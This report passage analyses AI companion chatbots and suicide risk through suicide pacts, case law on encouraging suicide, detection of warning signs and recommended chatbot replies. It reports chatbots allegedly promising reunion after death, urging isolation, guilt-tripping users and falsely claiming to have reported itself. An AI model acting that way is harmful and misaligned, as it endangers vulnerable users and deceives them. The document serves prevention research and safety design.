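Many couples in human pacts fear that illness or death will leave one of them alone. A chatbot doesn't fall ill, so a user can normally keep a companion by staying alive, and dying would end the relationship. A pact would make sense to the user only if they believed that the companion was waiting somewhere else, or that it was about to disappear and could be followed. Gemini allegedly encouraged Jonathan Gavalas to hold the first belief. The man attached to "Juliette" thought his companion was gone, but nothing published shows that he expected to join her.

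Belief in a shared fate could therefore reproduce part of the psychology of a pact, but far fewer users hold this belief than become attached to a chatbot. Nobody has tested how much the belief adds to a user's risk. With complete chat logs, researchers could better tell whether talk of reunion came before the user decided to die or described a decision already made.

### Pacts between strangers

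People can also make a pact without a prior relationship. The first known pact arranged online, in 2000, was between a Norwegian man and an Austrian woman. Another woman later said the man had met her on a forum and planned to die with her before he chose someone else. He had replaced one partner with another within a short time, unlike the people in Hemphill and Thornley's encapsulated unit, for whom nobody could replace the partner.

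Japan became known for such pacts soon afterward. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a research review, puts the deaths at about 60 a year, roughly 0.2 percent of Japanese suicides at the time. It describes forums that attracted people who felt excluded from society and exposed them to pressure from others who wanted to die. Many visitors to Japanese suicide websites felt they had nothing to live for, and some were afraid to die alone. Each of these people was isolated individually, unlike the pairs in older case reports, who shared their isolation.

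By mid-2015, journalists in mainland China had reported 62 internet pacts involving 159 people, an average of about 2.6 people per pact. Men outnumbered women by 2.3 to 1, and 84 percent of the people were in their twenties or thirties. News reports probably favor larger and more unusual incidents, so these figures may not represent all internet pacts.

Naviaux and colleagues write that pacts may account for a third of suicides in South Korea, citing a 2018 study by Lee and Kwon that counted tweets rather than deaths. *The Harmful Impact of Suicide and Self-Harm Content Online* (McTernan and Ryan, 2020) describes the study as an analysis of tweets that mentioned suicide pacts over 43 days. In a later paper, *Do media coverage of suicides and search frequency on suicides predict…* (2023), Lee attributes the figure of one third to a 2007 article in *The Economist* and acknowledges that nobody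 knows whether the tweets led to deaths.

The share is much lower in police records. Asia Business Daily's *More Than 400 People Killed Children or Partners Before Taking Their Own Lives* summarizes a different researcher's analysis of 107,995 South Korean suicides from 2013 to 2020. The researcher, Jinhee Lee, identified 1,519 people who died in joint suicides, or 1.4 percent. If a third of suicides were in pacts, there would have been about 36,000. Police may have missed some pacts, and the share may have fallen since 2007, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large. These records do not support the claim that pacts make up a third of South Korean suicides, and it should not be repeated as an estimate.

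In 48 percent of those joint suicides, the other person was not a relative or partner. This group includes friends and acquaintances as well as people who met to die together, so pacts between strangers made up at most about 0.7 percent of the country's suicides.

Stranger pacts show that two people can agree to die without a long, closed relationship, though such a relationship could still be harmful. These pacts and the chatbot cases both involve communicating online, but they are less alike than that suggests. Strangers in an internet pact have almost no relationship and come together because they plan to die. A user and an AI companion may have a long relationship, but only the user can die. Users also often start using the chatbot for ordinary reasons, such as shopping or schoolwork.

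Some people who offer to join a pact are predators. Lee notes that posts apparently seeking a partner were sometimes traps set by criminals. In 2017, a man in Japan murdered nine people he had found on Twitter, where they had written about suicide.

### Melchert-Dinkel, Carter and the law on encouragement

Courts have had to decide when a person who was never at risk is responsible for another's suicide. Minnesota prosecuted Melchert-Dinkel over the deaths of a man in England in 2005 and an 18-year-old student in Canada in 2008. State law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, and a judge convicted him in 2011.

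In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that the bans on advising and encouraging suicide violated the constitutional right to free speech. Prosecutors had argued that the Constitution does not protect speech that is part of a crime or incites one. The court replied that suicide itself is not a crime in Minnesota. It accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting life, but found that the bans covered too much speech, including general discussions of suicide with a particular person.

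The court upheld the ban on assistance. It read "assist" to mean giving someone what they need to die, which can include instructions, and considered such help a much more direct cause of death than encouragement. It sent the case back to the trial court, where a judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide and of attempting to assist the student's. An appeals court upheld the first conviction and reversed the second.

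The central issue in *Commonwealth v. Carter* was pressure rather than instructions. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014, at age 18. They lived in different towns and rarely met, so they communicated mostly by text message and phone. Carter at first urged him to get professional help, but after he rejected this, she began to support his plans and then to push him to carry them out. In one published exchange, Roy hinted that they should die together and she refused, so they had no pact.

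Massachusetts had no law against assisting suicide, and prosecutors charged Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which requires reckless conduct that causes a death. The trial judge convicted her because, after Roy stopped his attempt out of fear, she told him by phone to continue and did nothing to get help. The judge did not find that her many earlier messages had caused Roy's death.

The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Normally, one person's words are not the legal cause of another's death if the person who died chose to die. The court held that Carter's words did cause Roy's death, because her pressure overcame his will after he changed his mind. It also held that free speech did not protect her, because she committed manslaughter through her words. The court limited its ruling to reckless pressure that overcomes a vulnerable person's will to live, not ordinary conversations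 about the end of life. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

The evidence against Carter was weaker than the holding might suggest. Nobody recorded the phone call, so the court relied mainly on a text message she sent to a friend weeks later describing what she had said. In a chatbot case, a court could read the exact words of the conversation.

The two courts treated speech differently, but both looked for a close connection between particular words and the death, and neither needed a shared fate to find one. Their reasoning doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot, since a program can't be reckless. In a lawsuit over a chatbot, the question is what the company knew and whether it designed the product with reasonable care. But *Carter* does show that the most important replies in a transcript are those to someone who has become afraid and wants to stop. The complaint against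 Google alleges several such replies.

Under the *Homicide Act 1957*, a survivor in England who killed the other person in a pact is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. The survivor has to prove that there was a pact and that they had a "settled intention" of dying when they acted. If the other person died by their own act, the survivor can still face up to 14 years in prison under the *Suicide Act 1961* for encouraging or assisting the suicide. Someone who only pretended to want to die, as Melchert-Dinkel did, would fail the "settled intention" test, and so would a chatbot. But the test is meant to determine how much blame a survivor deserves, so it doesn't measure how strongly a false promise affected the person who died.

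### Four ways to describe the chatbot cases

A pact is one possible model for what happens between a suicidal user and a chatbot. The cases could also resemble encouragement by someone who will not die, coercive control by a partner, or the contagion that can follow media coverage of suicide. Each model leads to different expectations about what complete chat logs would contain and which users would be in most danger.

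| Model | What the logs should show | Who should be most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pact | A proposal, an acceptance, and talk of a shared fate before the decision | Devoted users who expect to lose the companion |
| Encouragement | Approval, instructions, or pressure when the user hesitates | Users who are already suicidal, whether or not they love the chatbot |
| Coercive control | Attacks on friends and family, jealousy, and guilt or threats about leaving, often before any mention of death | Users who have few other ties or have tried to leave |
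| Media contagion | Flattering descriptions of death that recur across many users' conversations | Vulnerable people who identify with the story, with a small effect on each |

The pact model fits the allegations about Gavalas best, and perhaps the published messages of the Belgian man. It also draws attention to the threat of separation, which the other models mostly leave out. But it doesn't fit cases like Zane Shamblin's, in which the chatbot acted as a friend and no one has reported a promise of reunion. Calling every case a pact would also suggest that the decision was mutual, when only one party was capable of deciding.

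The encouragement model covers more of the cases because it requires neither romance nor a shared fate. Carter's change from urging treatment to urging death has a partial parallel in chatbots, which discourage self-harm less reliably after a long conversation. But in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm much more often than they encouraged it, so a model based only on encouragement would leave out most of the poor replies. It would also leave out months in which a user gradually stopped confiding in anyone else.

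Coercive control, in which one partner dominates another through isolation, surveillance, humiliation and threats, with or without physical violence, better explains that earlier period. It has been a crime in intimate and family relationships in England and Wales since 2015. The Domestic Homicide Project, a police research program, counted 98 suspected suicides following domestic abuse there in the year to March 2024, compared with 80 killings by a current or former partner. It is hard to know how many of those suicides the abuse caused, but the total is more than three times the yearly number of pact deaths in the last national survey. In 2017, an English court sentenced Nicholas Allen for manslaughter after he admitted responsibility for the suicide of a former partner he had stalked and threatened. An abuser can therefore contribute to a suicide without proposing it or offering to die.

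Some chatbot behavior resembles an abusive partner's control. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to cut off his father, several companion apps made users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and one Character.AI companion threatened suicide when its user tried to leave. But an abusive partner's control usually rests on fear, money, a shared home or children. A chatbot has none of these holds on its user, who can close the app. Chatbots also often encourage people to see friends, and many users wrote the character's instructions themselves and describe the relationship as comforting. The comparison with an abusive partner fits particular messages better than it fits most relationships.

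Media contagion has the most research behind it. *Suicide and the news and information media* (2018), a critical review, found that most of 56 studies of newspaper coverage reported an association with later suicides, and that more coverage tended to have a larger effect. In Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, the risk of suicide was 43 percent higher than expected in the first week after an entertainer's suicide and 25 percent higher in the third. These are changes in population-wide rates, so the added risk for any one reader is very small.

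News of one kind of suicide may lead people to seek another. Lee found that about five more Twitter accounts a day sought a pact in the three days after coverage of an entertainer's suicide (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). After coverage of pacts, the number fell slightly, though this could have been chance. The study covered only three entertainers' deaths in six months, so one unusual week could have affected the result.

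If contagion applies to chatbots, it would explain why two companies' products allegedly described death to Gavalas and Shamblin in such similar terms. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories that make death sound noble or romantic, and one model can repeat them to millions of people. If these stories influence users, suicide rates among them might change slightly when a company replaces a model, but no one seems to have checked. The effect could also be protective. McTernan and Ryan cite an Australian study in which many people at risk reported less suicidal behavior after going online for reasons related to suicide.

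The contagion model leaves out the exchange between chatbot and user that makes escalation possible. A chatbot adapts its replies to what one person says, whereas a newspaper gives every reader the same article. The model may apply more directly to news about deaths linked to chatbots, because a report that presents such a death as a love story could influence vulnerable readers who have never used an AI companion.

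The best general description of the known cases is encouragement by a party that will not die, if encouragement includes going along with a plan as well as urging one. Coercive control helps explain how some users first became isolated. The pact model helps explain the few cases where a user expected to share a fate with the companion. The account of mutual amplification from research on technological folie à deux describes the feedback between user and companion better than any of these models, and it is compatible with all four.

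### The people are different too

Even where the psychology looks similar, the people involved have little in common. In Western records, those who die in suicide pacts are typically older married people, often facing illness, while the lawsuits over chatbots mostly concern much younger people.

This limits what researchers can infer about chatbots from human pacts. A couple in their seventies may fear that one of them will have to move into a nursing home. A 16-year-old with a chatbot has no equivalent problem. Better care for physical illness is one of the more plausible ways to prevent pacts, but it would do little for that teenager. Researchers also cannot apply the rate of pacts among married couples to companion users.

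People in internet pacts are closer in age to the chatbot users in lawsuits than older couples are, and they have different problems. In the South Korean police data, money was the main cause in 33.0 percent of joint suicides, mental health in 24.2 percent, and physical illness in only 9.9 percent. But people in internet pacts were often already looking for someone to die with. The human pairs that match companion users in both age and attachment are young friends and couples whose families oppose the relationship, such as the two boys in Cape Town and the couple in Nepal. These pairs are the most relevant comparison, but the evidence on them is the weakest because it comes mostly from single case reports.

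The mismatch could shrink as more older people use companions. Someone in their seventies who is ill, recently widowed and confiding mainly in a chatbot would have more in common with the people in pact records than a teenager does. They would also have a different reason to think about reunion after death, because they could be hoping to rejoin a husband or wife who had died. A chatbot that imitated the dead spouse could make that hope harder to distinguish from ordinary grief.

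## Which warning signs could be detected, and how reliably?

Software could detect several signs of a closed, escalating relationship in the text of a conversation. Checking the chatbot's own replies is safest, because a mistake there doesn't label a user as suicidal. Finding users who are planning suicide is much harder, because they are so rare in any one week that even a good detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

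### Six signs to look for

The factors proposed for human pacts and the chatbot behavior seen in chat logs suggest six warning signs. No one has tested whether these signs predict a crisis, alone or together, and each can have a harmless explanation.

| Factor | What might appear in a conversation | A harmless explanation | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The user mentions friends and relatives less than before | The user now uses the chatbot mainly for work | Weeks |
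| Closed dyad | The user has told nobody else, or writes "only you understand" | The subject is private, or the family is unsafe to tell | One conversation or more |
| Dominant partner | One side returns to death after the other objects | The user is writing a story or discussing a past crisis | One conversation |
| Romantic framing | Either side describes death as reunion or loyalty | Grief, religious belief or fiction | One message, read in context |
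| Threat of dissolution | The user expects to lose the companion, or faces a breakup or court date | Ordinary annoyance about an update | One message, read in context |
| The chatbot's part | Its replies grow more exclusive or more affirming | The user asked for a character who talks this way | One conversation or more |

To detect that a user's social world is shrinking, a system would have to compare the user's recent messages with earlier ones. Suppose someone mentions a person they know in 40 of every 100 messages in March but only 10 of every 100 in June. That drop might be a warning sign, whereas a consistently low count might only mean that the user has always talked about chess. Counting mentions is also too crude, because a complaint about a sister would count as much as a plan to visit her.

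Secrecy is easier to spot when a user states it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. When a user writes "I haven't told anyone", a chatbot could also address the secrecy in its reply. But some people have good reasons for secrecy, such as a violent partner who reads their messages.

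Research on suicide in general supports some of these signs. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combined 37 studies that compared people who died by suicide with people who did not. Social isolation had an odds ratio of 4.0 (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 7.7), relationship conflict 5.0, and an adverse event within the past month 10.4. Relatives supplied most of this information after the death, and the results for isolation varied widely between studies. None of the 40 factors studied covers secrecy from others or romantic framing, so the case for those two signs depends on case reports and lawsuits.

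### Monitoring the chatbot's replies

A company can check whether its chatbot is becoming more possessive without assessing the user's state of mind. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a detector they built at Microsoft to look for eight behaviors in chatbot replies. In four of these, the chatbot claims a human trait: consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user violate someone's privacy.

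The best version worked in two stages. A lightweight classifier screened every reply, and a language model checked only those the classifier marked as likely. On human-labeled replies, an average of 86 percent of its flags were correct (the precision), and it found 76 percent of the real instances (the recall). It did worst on claims of emotion, which are hard to separate from politeness. The test conditions favored the detector, since the researchers had deliberately provoked the behaviors and one person supplied the human labels.

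Akpinar and colleagues also ran the detector on real conversations. It flagged 14.9 percent of replies in the DelusionEval logs, which come from people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. For a broad sample of ordinary conversations, they report 1.5 percent for the two-stage detector and 0.4 percent for the language model alone. Those two numbers look reversed, because the two-stage detector flags only what the language model also flags, so its rate can't be higher. Both rates are about a tenth of the DelusionEval rate or less.

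Flags also came in runs. After a reply that asked the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do the same. This makes repeated flags more informative than single ones, but it doesn't prove escalation, because the same pattern would appear if the chatbot were possessive throughout some conversations and never in others.

A false alarm about a reply does little harm, because the company can have the model write a different one. But this approach misses users in crisis when the chatbot's replies are bland. The eight behaviors also leave out flattering descriptions of death, which both Gemini and ChatGPT allegedly produced, so a company would need to add that category.

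### Why a filter on single messages misses a slow rise

A filter that reads one message at a time alerts only when that message crosses a threshold. Suppose it scores each message for hopelessness from 0 to 1 and alerts at 0.8. A user whose messages all score 0.45 for a month would never trigger it. A running total can catch this. Write *x*ₜ for the score of message *t* and *S*ₜ for the total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.3)

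In this invented example, the system subtracts 0.3 from each message's score and adds the result to a running total. Each message scoring 0.45 adds 0.15, so a system that alerts when the total reaches 1 would do so at the seventh message. One message scoring 0.7 would add 0.4, and four calm messages at 0.2 would bring the total back to zero. Factories use the same method to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. A system meant to detect change would replace the 0.3 with a value based on the user's usual score, so that it didn't keep flagging people who always write gloomily.

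The total should be able to fall, because conversations can improve. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tracked chatbots' replies to simulated users with different vulnerabilities and found that concerning behavior increased as conversations went on. The increase was steeper when the simulated users had mania or psychosis and more gradual when they had depression. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some became worrying soon after the first turn, and some got worse and then improved.

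Adding up scores doesn't help when the detector misclassifies an ambiguous phrase such as "coming home" because it lacks the earlier messages. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), which presents a dataset of Chinese group chats, similarly notes that judging suicide risk in conversations between people often requires several turns of context. Even some tests of long conversations omit this context. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues simulated 157,054 turns and had a model judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely. The model received a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only because of something said before.

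Risk can also build up over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specialized model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

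The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for only a limited time, which reduces that harm but could also erase the record of a slow decline.

### How well do current systems recognize a crisis?

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played one of six people in crisis. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. A second language model judged whether each chatbot reply matched the seriousness of the risk, and fixed rules combined those judgments into a verdict on the whole conversation. The table shows how often the verdict was full recognition.

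| Chatbot | Suicidal thoughts | Explicit planning |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% |

Scores may have fallen at the planning stage partly because of the scoring rule. A conversation got full marks only if the chatbot caught every message about planning, and conversations about planning contain more of those messages. But the same rule applied to every chatbot, and GPT-5.5 still passed every time. Six experts reviewed the scoring definitions, but the paper doesn't report how often a person would have agreed with the judge's verdicts.

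A chatbot can recognize a crisis and still reply unsafely. Grok fully recognized the risk in 85 percent of its conversations, yet 82.5 percent of them contained at least five instances of harmful behavior. Developers therefore need to measure detection and the safety of replies separately.

Researchers also need to test how well detectors work on users who hold back. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) varies how openly its simulated users disclose and how much danger they are in, and has clinicians and a language model complete the same rating form. Detectors that learn from expert judgments have an imperfect standard to copy, because experts who judged ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time.

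Asking the companion to monitor itself is risky. Aquilina and colleagues tried having chatbots assess a user's distress before replying, but this did nothing to stop them from affirming delusions. Having them check for a delusion and then plan the reply helped, but the models most likely to affirm a delusion were also unreliable at recognizing one. A separate detector that hasn't taken part in the conversation seems a better choice.

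During the conversations in which Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, ChatGPT also told him that it had reported itself to OpenAI, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company's safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation, according to Futurism. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations at the time, and had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

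OpenAI now looks for such signs and can alert teenagers' parents when their accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

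Two alerts from 450 prompts don't give us a miss rate, because many of those prompts may not have called for an alert. But sending no alert after explicit statements about suicide is a serious failure if parents are relying on the system. In August, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had already listed the rate of missed alerts as unknown to the public.

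### How many users show these signs?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that an equal share show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The attachment category is meant to cover exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, so it does not include everyone who loves a companion.

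ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each estimate corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, that would be about 1.35 million people a week, but OpenAI did not give a new rate in that update or in its May 2026 post on context.

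The users most relevant to a comparison with suicide pacts are those who show signs of both attachment to the chatbot and suicidal planning. OpenAI says these categories overlap but doesn't say by how much. If the two were unrelated, only about 1,800 people a week would have shown both in 2025 (0.0015 × 0.0015 × 800 million). If they always occurred together, 1.2 million would have. If OpenAI published the actual number, researchers could learn more from it about the link between attachment and suicide than from either of the separate estimates.

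OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially as its methods improve. It doesn't publish their error rates, and even a small error rate can greatly distort estimates of something this rare.

### What a flag would mean

Take one million users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 1,500 people, are planning suicide. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it flags 90 percent of those people, and a specificity of 99 percent, meaning that it correctly passes over 99 percent of everyone else. It finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are planning suicide, is

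1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12 percent

Specificity has a much larger effect on this result than most people would guess.

| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% |

With about seven false alarms for every correct flag, an intervention is justified only if it helps a person in danger at least seven times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake. A kind question can easily meet that standard, but sending the police to someone's home may not, because a visit can frighten or endanger a person who was never at risk.

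A question can also act as a second test. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system that asks for clarification of figurative or ambiguous statements before deciding whether to escalate. Suppose the answers identify 90 percent of the people who are planning suicide and clear 95 percent of those who are not. Of the 11,335 people flagged by the first test, 1,215 would remain flagged correctly and about 500 falsely, raising the positive predictive value to 71 percent. But the number of people missed would grow from 150 to 285. The real gain would probably be smaller, because someone who hides a plan from the first test may also hide it from the second.

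Human reviewers could not check every flag. With 900 million weekly users, the original detector would flag about 10 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take about 21,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages they already receive.

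False alarms also add up over time. If each user who is not in danger had a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged each week, independently of other weeks, 41 percent of these users would be flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the same people would probably trigger many of the alarms, so fewer users would be flagged, but each of them more often.

### Why doctors can't predict suicide well either

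Identifying someone who is writing about a suicide plan is easier than predicting who will die. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed statistical models that often had good overall accuracy. But for most of the models that predicted death by suicide, no more than about 1 percent of the people labeled high-risk died by suicide.

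The strong associations that Favril and colleagues found are consistent with this. A history of self-harm had an odds ratio of 10.1 for suicide. If 10 in every 100,000 people without that history died by suicide in a year, about 100 in every 100,000 people with it would. The history matters a great deal for prevention, but about 999 of every 1,000 people who have it would not die by suicide that year.

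A chatbot service may receive messages every night, including some that a patient would never share with a doctor, so it could notice a change within days. But it lacks a clinician's knowledge of the person's medical history, and it can't see their face or call a relative. No published study has linked flags in chatbot conversations to later suicide attempts, so no one knows whether the service's advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

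A flag should prompt a conversation about how the person is now. It can't predict who will attempt suicide, and someone who isn't flagged may still be at risk.

### Fiction, grief and ordinary romance

Some users would trigger more false alarms than others. A novelist may write about lovers who die together, and a widow may say she looks forward to seeing her husband again. Couples and people in happy relationships with an AI companion also say things like "only you understand me" without any danger.

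Role-play can make detection less reliable. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their detector to excerpts from Replika, the detector's language model flagged 26.7 percent of replies for claiming to have a body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1 percent described actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in role-play, compared with 25.1 percent of the rest. The model may have treated fiction as literal claims. The researchers had also left requests for role-play out of the classifiers' training data, so the data included little of the kind of writing that companion users produce most.

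Detection systems shouldn't exempt fiction altogether, because a person can express a real plan through a character. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, hypothetical or exploratory talk doesn't automatically trigger an alarm, and the system looks for signs of current danger. A novelist who writes about a character's death has given no such sign, but that changes if the novelist says the chapter is about them.

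The evidence doesn't show that a recent death by itself raises the risk of suicide. In the studies that Favril and colleagues combined, bereavement had an odds ratio of only 1.2, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.1. Talk of reuniting with the person who died would be more worrying if it came with hopelessness, secrecy or a set date.

### What tracking relationships would cost in privacy

To detect that a user is becoming isolated, a company would have to record whom the user mentions and how those relationships are going. This record could reveal an affair, a family illness or a sexual orientation the user has told nobody about. It would also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to use the service. A thief or an abusive partner who got into the account could exploit the record, and a court could order the company to hand it over.

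People who know that software is scoring their relationships may also stop confiding in it. Those who fear police visits or forced treatment would probably stop first, and some of them may have nobody else to tell. Hiding the monitoring would be worse, because users who discovered it later would have good reason to distrust the chatbot and any help it offered.

Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. A former member of OpenAI's review team told the Pulitzer Center that the work felt like reading people's diaries. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that parents can't read a teenager's conversations by default and may receive a notification only after the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. This keeps most teenagers' conversations private from their parents, but a stranger may still read the messages that led to the alert.

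Akpinar and colleagues recommend scoring only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they are no longer needed. They also warn against using the flags to judge individual users. These safeguards are a sensible minimum, but scoring only the replies doesn't fully protect users' privacy, because chatbots often repeat what users have told them.

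A company could reduce the risk further by keeping a running score and discarding the text behind it, but then neither the user nor a reviewer could find out why the system had raised an alarm, or correct it. A company could also ask users for permission before tracking the most intrusive sign, which is that they mention other people less often. Someone who has been through a crisis before might welcome a system that detects when they stop talking about their friends.

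## What should a chatbot do when the signs appear?

When a user starts to sound suicidal, the chatbot should stop any role-play, ask directly about suicide, and disagree with hopeless conclusions. It should keep talking with the person while helping them reach someone else. No trial has tested whether such replies prevent suicide attempts. The case for them comes from clinical practice, simulated conversations, and what is known about human pacts and the chatbot deaths. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or contact a local crisis line or emergency services elsewhere.

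### What the replies should do

A chatbot should never agree to a shared death or tell a user that they will be together afterward, as chatbots allegedly did with Jonathan Gavalas and the Belgian man. Nobody knows how much such a promise adds to a user's risk, but companies lose almost nothing by forbidding it. The chatbot needn't dispute a user's religious beliefs, such as a widow's hope of seeing her husband again, but it shouldn't claim that it will be there too. The same rule should cover friendly praise of death, like the message Zane Shamblin allegedly received.

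To deal with romantic framing, a chatbot also has to leave the role-play when it can't tell whether the user is still playing. Sewell Setzer's companion objected when he talked plainly about suicide but answered a phrase about coming home as part of the story. Some developers disagree. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi, said in 2024 that a companion should remain itself even if a user mentions self-harm, according to the crisis-care publication #CrisisTalk. A user may well trust the character more than an official-sounding notice, but the chatbot can keep a warm tone while it states that it is an AI and that the story has stopped. This is meant to remove the ambiguity, not to end the user's attachment, which often persists despite reminders that a companion is an AI.

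The chatbot should also never claim to need the user. A person who feels responsible for a partner's survival is easier to pressure, as the Italian pact showed. Chen and Hiniker describe a student who told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved him. Neither user was in crisis, but a suicidal person has even less energy to spend reassuring a program. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) reports that Google already tries to stop Gemini from expressing needs to minors. Adults have the same reasons to want this protection.

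Disagreeing with hopeless conclusions is the main remedy for sycophancy. Psychiatrists who treat delusions acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the false belief behind it, an approach Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. Therapists do something similar with despair. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a therapist who hears that a patient feels like a burden and suggests looking at the evidence together.

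The simulations support this advice more strongly for delusions than for ordinary hopelessness. When a simulated user had a delusion, chatbots that accepted the user's premises for more replies in a row tended to steer the user toward help less often (correlation −0.44). Without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Chatbots that gave emotional validation for many replies in a row tended to steer users toward help less often in both kinds of conversation, so a chatbot needs to do more than sympathize.

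Too much disagreement can also drive people away. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more than its other models and found that this could feel excessive to users. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, Haiku was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, but both models nearly always avoided confirming delusions, so a chatbot can disagree safely without dismissing users' feelings.

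Bringing in another person addresses both isolation and closure. Several human pacts ended when someone outside learned of them in time. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that chatbots could act like members of the public trained in Question, Persuade and Refer, who ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it. A chatbot could ask whom the user would find easiest to tell and help write the first message. It should offer a choice of whom to contact, because a relative may be unsafe and some people avoid helplines for fear of the police or forced hospital treatment.

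The chatbot should keep replying. Someone who has told nobody else could experience a sudden stop as abandonment, which Saltz and Leibowicz argue may itself be a harm. Anthropic lets some Claude models end abusive conversations but has told them not to do so when users might harm themselves or others, according to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*.

### One message and two replies

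Suppose a woman has talked every night for months with a romantic companion called Leo. Tonight she writes that she is exhausted, that nobody would notice if she were gone, and that she wants to come home to him. Earlier in the week she mentioned a phone call from her sister.

A poor reply would stay in the story, with Leo telling her that he has been waiting, that only he understands how tired she is, and that she doesn't owe anyone an explanation. A filter for explicit statements about suicide might not flag this. But if she is thinking about suicide, Leo has welcomed the idea and given her a reason not to call her sister.

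A better reply might read: "I'm stopping the story here because what you wrote could mean you're thinking about suicide. Are you? I'm an AI, and I'm not waiting for you anywhere. You sound worn out, and I'm sorry tonight is so hard. I don't agree that nobody would notice. Your sister phoned you this week. Could you call her now, or call or text 988? I can help you work out what to say, and you can keep writing to me while you do it."

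If she was only playing, the interruption has taken a few seconds. If she answers yes, the chatbot should ask whether she is in immediate danger and, if so, urge her to contact the emergency services. The reply also offers 988 because her sister may be the wrong person to contact. The chatbot knows about the call only from a saved note, and the two may have argued. Nobody has tested this wording, and someone in acute distress might need it in shorter pieces.

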